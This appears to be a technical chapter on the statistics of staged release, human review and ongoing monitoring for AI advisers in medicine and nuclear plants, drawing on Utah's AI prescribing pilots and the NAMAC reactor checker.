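Bishop and colleagues developed a calculation, which they call confidence bootstrapping, for releasing self-driving cars in stages. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the assessor uses the cars' record so far to calculate a cautious lower bound on the chance that they will not fail during a limited future period, called the "confidence horizon". The cars operate only within that period. If they do so safely, the longer record raises the next bound, and the developer can expose more people to the system.

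The bound comes from conservative Bayesian inference. It applies to the chance that a system with n successes behind it will also get through the next t demands, whereas the earlier section bounded the probability of failure on demand (pfd). *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) includes this measure, and its examples show that an assessor can claim a higher chance of success with stronger prior beliefs or with a record that is long compared with the next stage.

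The antibiotic adviser can serve as an example. The assessor has 90% prior confidence that its pfd is at most 0.0001, and doctors have found no errors in its first 100 prescriptions. The hospital will accept a 5% chance of any failure in the next stage. The assessor then works out how long that stage can be:

1. A system with pfd x has a chance of (1 − x)¹⁰⁰ of passing the first 100 cases and (1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁺ᵗ of passing those and t more.
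2. The worst case puts the 90% of confidence at a pfd of exactly 0.0001.
3. It puts the other 10% at one higher value, x. If x were very high, the adviser would probably have failed already. If it were very low, the adviser would probably survive the next stage too. The worst value is somewhere between.
4. The chance of t more successes is therefore

[0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁺ᵗ + 0.1 × (1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁺ᵗ] / [0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰ + 0.1 × (1 − x)¹⁰⁰],

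and the assessor uses the x that makes it lowest.

The longest stage that keeps this chance at 95% or more is 156 prescriptions, and the worst x is about 0.6%. If the adviser gets through that stage, the assessor repeats the calculation with 256 successes:

| Prescriptions so far without a failure | Longest next stage |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 100 | 156 |
| 256 | 250 |
| 506 | 321 |
| 827 | 368 |

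In the first row, there is no unsupervised stage, because the 10% doubt includes the possibility that the system could always fail. No stage can exceed 512 prescriptions, because even an adviser that exactly met the goal of 0.0001 would have a 5% chance of failing within about that many. A hospital that wanted longer stages would have to accept more risk in each one or justify a stricter goal.

The 5% applies to each stage separately. Over the four stages in the table, which cover 1,095 prescriptions, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 17%. The stages limit how many patients the hospital exposes before it looks at the results again.

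Most of the confidence still comes from the prior. With 80% prior confidence instead of 90%, the first unsupervised stage would shrink from 156 prescriptions to 70. An assessor who initially treated every pfd as equally likely would give the adviser only a 39% chance of handling 156 more prescriptions without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the next patients are like the previous ones. If a hospital began with its general ward and then added intensive care, the first stage would provide little evidence about the new patients.

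### Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions

Nolla Health, a digital health company, began a staged release in Utah on October 5, 2026. Its AI system examines photographs of a patient's face and a questionnaire, and can issue a first prescription for acne. The company says that no other American state regulator has authorized AI to issue initial prescriptions. These are the stages as ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports them, with the 95% upper bound on the error rate if reviewers find no errors:

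| Stage | Patients | Review | Minimum length | Upper bound with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | Four weeks | 3% |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks | 0.6% |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician | Not stated | Depends on the sample |

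The bounds assume one prescription per patient and a system that does not change between stages. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as the next 500 or so patients. If that is right, the total would be about 600 and the bound 0.5%.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. These requirements allow some errors. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 10%. With 25 in 500, it is about 7%. A system that physicians would disagree with 10% of the time has about a 6% chance of meeting the 95% target in the first stage.

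The second requirement is strict but has limited power to detect rare harm. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no serious harm among 500 patients. Some side effects may also appear only after a stage has ended.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If the system made no errors on those cases, and they resembled the patients who now use the app, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.03%, far below anything the pilot can establish. KSL's report does not give the number of errors. The live stages are therefore most useful for finding problems that could not show up in stored cases, such as poor photographs or patients who leave something out of the questionnaire.

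Routine review becomes much less likely to catch errors in the third stage. If five of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were wrong, a 10% sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. The extra review of side effects and referrals should find some of the errors the sample misses, but Nolla would have to exclude the cases chosen for that review from the error rate estimate because they are more likely than average to involve a mistake.

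Another Utah pilot changed its stages in a way hospitals could copy. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and it originally moved to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now has to reach 250 separately. If only five of the first 250 prescriptions had been for heart drugs, a perfect record on those five would have left an upper bound of 45% on the error rate for that group. A perfect record on 250 heart prescriptions would lower the bound to 1.2%.

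### The physician as oracle and the short list of drugs

A physician who sees the AI's choice first may approve a plausible mistake, as the evidence on over-reliance suggests, so approval does not prove that the choice was right. If reviewers miss 30% of wrong prescriptions, finding no errors in 500 cases supports an upper bound on the error rate of about 0.85%, rather than the 0.6% that would apply if they caught every error.

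A second reviewer in the first stage catches more errors, but how many more depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same ones. If each independently misses 30% of errors, only 9% get past both. If they tend to overlook the same subtle errors, close to 30% could get past both. The second stage requires only one physician's review, so the oracle becomes weaker just as prescriptions start to reach patients without prior approval.

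Disagreement can be misleading too. Two good dermatologists may choose different creams for the same face, and a system that agreed with neither might still be safe. If the two physicians in the first stage wrote down their own choices before seeing the AI's, Nolla could compare how often they disagreed with each other and how often the AI disagreed with them. If the AI disagreed with them on 6% of patients, that would be a concern if they differed from each other on 1%, but not if they differed on 10%.

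A draft Utah law would set a standard for this kind of review, defining meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The pilot's first stage seems designed to meet that definition, but the weekly review in the second stage could not, because it happens after the output reaches the patient. The state office posted the draft on November 24, 2026, for the 2027 legislative session and is still asking for comments.

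Restricting which drugs a system can prescribe limits the harm an error can do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows Nolla's system to prescribe only topical acne drugs from an approved list, and clinicians handle anything else. Prescribing the wrong cream is usually less dangerous than prescribing the wrong pill, so the state can tolerate a higher error rate than it could for antibiotics. The short list also makes the system easier to test.

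But the list can't protect a patient whose spots are not acne. The cream itself might do no harm, but another disease would go untreated. The rule for referring patients to a clinician has to catch such cases, so reviewers should count how many it misses. Utah's office requires companies to treat a referral as the system working correctly, and writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring fewer patients.

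### Checking NAMAC's advice while an accident unfolds

Physicians can review an acne prescription a week later, but in a reactor accident there is no time for a person to review each recommendation. NAMAC's discrepancy checker therefore compares the forecast with what actually happens after the operator acts. In the version that Wang and colleagues evaluated in 2024, it works like this:

1. When NAMAC makes a recommendation, it stores the forecast that goes with it.
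2. At a set time after the recommendation, the checker takes new sensor readings and tests whether the data coverage of the diagnosis network extends to them.
3. If it does not, the checker treats the discrepancy as too large and issues a command to shut the reactor down.
4. If it does, the network infers the current fuel temperature. The checker compares this and one other quantity with the stored forecast.
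5. If either gap exceeds its limit, the checker signals for a shutdown. Otherwise the reactor runs on until the next checking time.

The original checker averaged the gap over time, while the 2024 version uses only the gap at the moment of checking. Suppose the limit is 10°C and five readings give gaps of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 20°C. The average is 5.2°C, so the original checker would let the reactor keep running, while the newer one would shut it down at the fifth reading. Shutting down is safer if the fuel is really heating up, but needless if a brief sensor error caused the 20°C gap.

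The checking times matter as much as the limits. In the 2020 demonstration, the fuel temperature would have peaked 53 seconds into the accident without any action, so a first check at 50 seconds would come too late to help much. A check just after the operator acts might miss a bad forecast, because an error that grows by 0.5°C each second takes 20 seconds to reach a 10°C limit.

Data coverage also matters earlier, when NAMAC chooses a diagnosis network. If the network's uncertainty is too high, NAMAC looks for another in its collection. Wang and colleagues assumed that it always finds a suitable one. In a real accident unlike any in the training data, there may be no suitable network, and the operator would then need a fallback that does not depend on NAMAC's advice.

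Confidence in a recommendation stays at 79% even when every check succeeds, mainly because of doubt about the checker's two limits. Better evidence for those limits would therefore raise confidence more than further improving the data coverage test would.

### The cost of needless shutdowns

Each check adds a chance of shutting the reactor down needlessly. In its best result, the data coverage gate wrongly held 86 of 5,773 accurate predictions, or 1.5%. If an accident involves ten checks and false holds are independent, about 14% of accidents with sound advice would end in a needless shutdown. If the false holds are concentrated in the same few accidents, the figure could be as low as 1.5%. With the more cautious threshold, which stayed within the training range, the gate wrongly held 27% of accurate predictions. Ten independent checks would then cause a needless shutdown in about 96% of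 accidents with sound advice.

These shutdowns can do more harm than the checker prevents. If a shutdown is 1% as bad as overheated fuel, as assumed earlier, needless shutdowns in 14% of accidents do as much harm as overheated fuel in 0.14% of accidents. A checker that catches 90% of wrong recommendations prevents about that much harm if the adviser is wrong in 0.16% of accidents. The checker is therefore barely worth having for an adviser that just meets the target of 0.2%. If the adviser is wrong in 2% of accidents, the checker prevents more than ten times as much harm as it causes.

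Needless shutdowns are difficult to count because nobody sees what would have happened without them. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with a self-driving car's safety monitor. If the car brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a crash. They recommend writing down in advance what counts as a correct intervention, recording the data from just before each intervention, and using those data to reconstruct what would have happened without it. A plant could replay the recorded accident in a simulator without the shutdown, although the result would be only as accurate as the simulator.

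The records need to include the software version and operating conditions at each check, as Salako and Muhammad advise. An engineer who finds five needless shutdowns in a year of records can't do much about them without knowing whether they all followed the same update.

### How long a change takes to show

A system can also get worse gradually, without any single case that looks alarming. A sequential test updates its result after every case, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for an annual review. A common version, known as CUSUM, compares the usual rate of some event, p₀, with a worse rate that the hospital wants to detect, p₁. It keeps a running score that starts at zero:

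- When the event happens, add ln(p₁ / p₀).
- When it does not, add ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)), which is negative.
- If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
- If the score reaches a threshold, raise an alarm.

Suppose the adviser usually refers 15% of prescriptions to a pharmacist and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 25%. Each referral adds 0.51 to the score, and each case without a referral subtracts 0.13. With a threshold of 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000, false alarms come at least 10,000 cases apart on average. After the rate rises to 25%, the score climbs by about 0.034 per case, so the alarm comes after roughly 270 cases.

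The next table applies the same threshold to four signals in a hospital with 10,000 prescriptions a year. The second and third rows assume that pharmacists review a random 10% of cases.

| What the hospital watches | Change to detect | Cases until the alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | 15% to 25% | 270 | 10 days |
| Wrong recommendations among those passed | 0.46% to 5.8% | 97 reviewed | 6 weeks |
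| Calibration of answers given with 95% confidence | 95% right to 90% right | 450 reviewed | At least 5 months |
| Severe failures | 0.01% to 0.05% | 22,750 | Over 2 years, even with every case reviewed |

The referral rate is the easiest signal to track because nobody has to judge whether an answer was right, but it can miss the most important changes. In the earlier example used for the second row, it rose only from 13.2% to 14.0%, so the first test would almost certainly have taken a long time to detect the change, while the audit detected it in six weeks. By then, about 56 wrong recommendations would have gone through.

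Severe failures are too rare for this kind of test. Even when the rate increases fivefold, as in the last row, about 11 patients would receive a severely wrong prescription before the alarm. A hospital that expects one such failure a year should investigate each one immediately. Engineers call an organized process for this a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), and Pan and colleagues include one in their programme for AI.

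The problem is worse at a reactor. An adviser that meets the 0.2% target and faces one pump accident every two years would fail about once in 1,000 years, so its failure count will be zero even if it is getting worse. The plant has to monitor something it can measure more often, such as the gap between NAMAC's forecasts and the sodium temperatures measured during normal operation. This could reveal a drifting sensor within days, but it provides less evidence about how the networks would behave in an accident.

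Pan and colleagues also warn that successive cases in a data stream are related, and that the usual formulas do not account for this. If a clinic for drug-resistant infections meets every Tuesday, referrals will arrive in clusters and the test will raise more false alarms than the formula predicts. The hospital can run the test on last year's records first and adjust the threshold until the number of false alarms is acceptable.

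### Which changes make old evidence out of date

When the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow changes, according to Pan and colleagues, the developer must document the change and retest every part that it affects. They suggest that the reliability argument itself should list the events that trigger new tests. For the antibiotic adviser, such a list might look like this:

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | What to retest |
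|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Failure rate, calibration, the gate's results | The whole system, on new cases |
| New prompt | The same | The whole system, on cases that nobody used while writing the prompt |
| Updated drug database | Results for prescriptions that depend on the new entries | Those prescriptions, then a sample of the rest |
| New gate threshold | Pass rate and residual failure rate | The gate, on cases that played no part in choosing the threshold |
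| New group of patients | Failure rate in use, calibration, the gate's results | The whole system, on patients from that group |
| New display program | Evidence that the screen shows the right drug | The display, with a few complete cases |

Changing the prompt can affect every answer, so it belongs near the top of the list even though it looks like a small change. The display program can't alter what the model recommends, so the old tests of the model remain valid if engineers can show that the connection between the two has not changed.

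The developer may not notice when staff start using the system for a new group of patients, because the developer hasn't changed the software. For example, a nurse in a children's ward might start using a system that the hospital tested only on adults. The software can prevent this by checking the patient's age and ward and withholding recommendations for any group outside the approved list.

The system can change without the hospital's knowledge, particularly if the hospital rents the model. As a precaution, the hospital can send the same 200 test cases every night and compare the answers with the previous ones. If an update changes 2% of answers, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 will differ. The hospital would have to turn off random word choice or repeat each case to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for an update. A difference caused by an update would mean that the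 old evidence describes a different system, though the new version may not be worse.

Systems that learn from their own experience raise this problem with every update they keep. Pan and colleagues recommend requalifying the system with each update and having a person confirm the important changes. A hospital would find that hard to do every night, so it would be more practical to collect the updates and test them together every few months.

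As with the self-driving car's version B, the developer may keep some credit for the old record if there are good grounds to believe the new system is at least as safe. In a staged release, a cautious developer would return to an earlier stage after any change in the first two rows of the table. If an acne system's model changed after 400 patients, the 400 good results would belong to the old model, and the remaining 100 patients could support an upper bound of only 3% for the new one.

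### What regulators ask for

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot approve a medical pilot without a signature from the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses physicians. The office describes four steps before approval: an initial check of the proposal, a review by independent clinicians, discussion with a working group of the Medical Licensing Board, and revisions by the company. New applicants will also have to go through a third-party technical evaluation.

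Each company may propose its own safety benchmarks, but the regulators have to approve them. A company that misses one cannot move to the next stage. Each company also sends the office a monthly report, and the office checks the key figures. The licensing board has raised concerns about how the prescribing pilots are supervised, and the office says it has met with the board to work through them.

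The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to depart from its safety protocol only if all parties approve and sign a written amendment. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm the system causes. The agreement lasts 12 months from the day the system becomes available, and a company can request up to two one-year extensions. The office can end a pilot at any time.

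American nuclear plants have a more general rule on changes, 10 CFR 50.59. The version the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1999 allowed a plant's owner to make some changes without prior approval, but not if they met any of eight criteria. For instance, the owner needed approval for a change that would more than minimally increase the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety, or that might cause a malfunction with a different result from any in the plant's safety analysis. The commission began a broad revision of its regulations in 2025, so the current wording may differ.

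Under criteria like these, better average accuracy would not by itself justify retraining an adviser such as NAMAC. If the new version could recommend a pump speed that the old one never did, the owner would have to work out what would happen if that advice were wrong.
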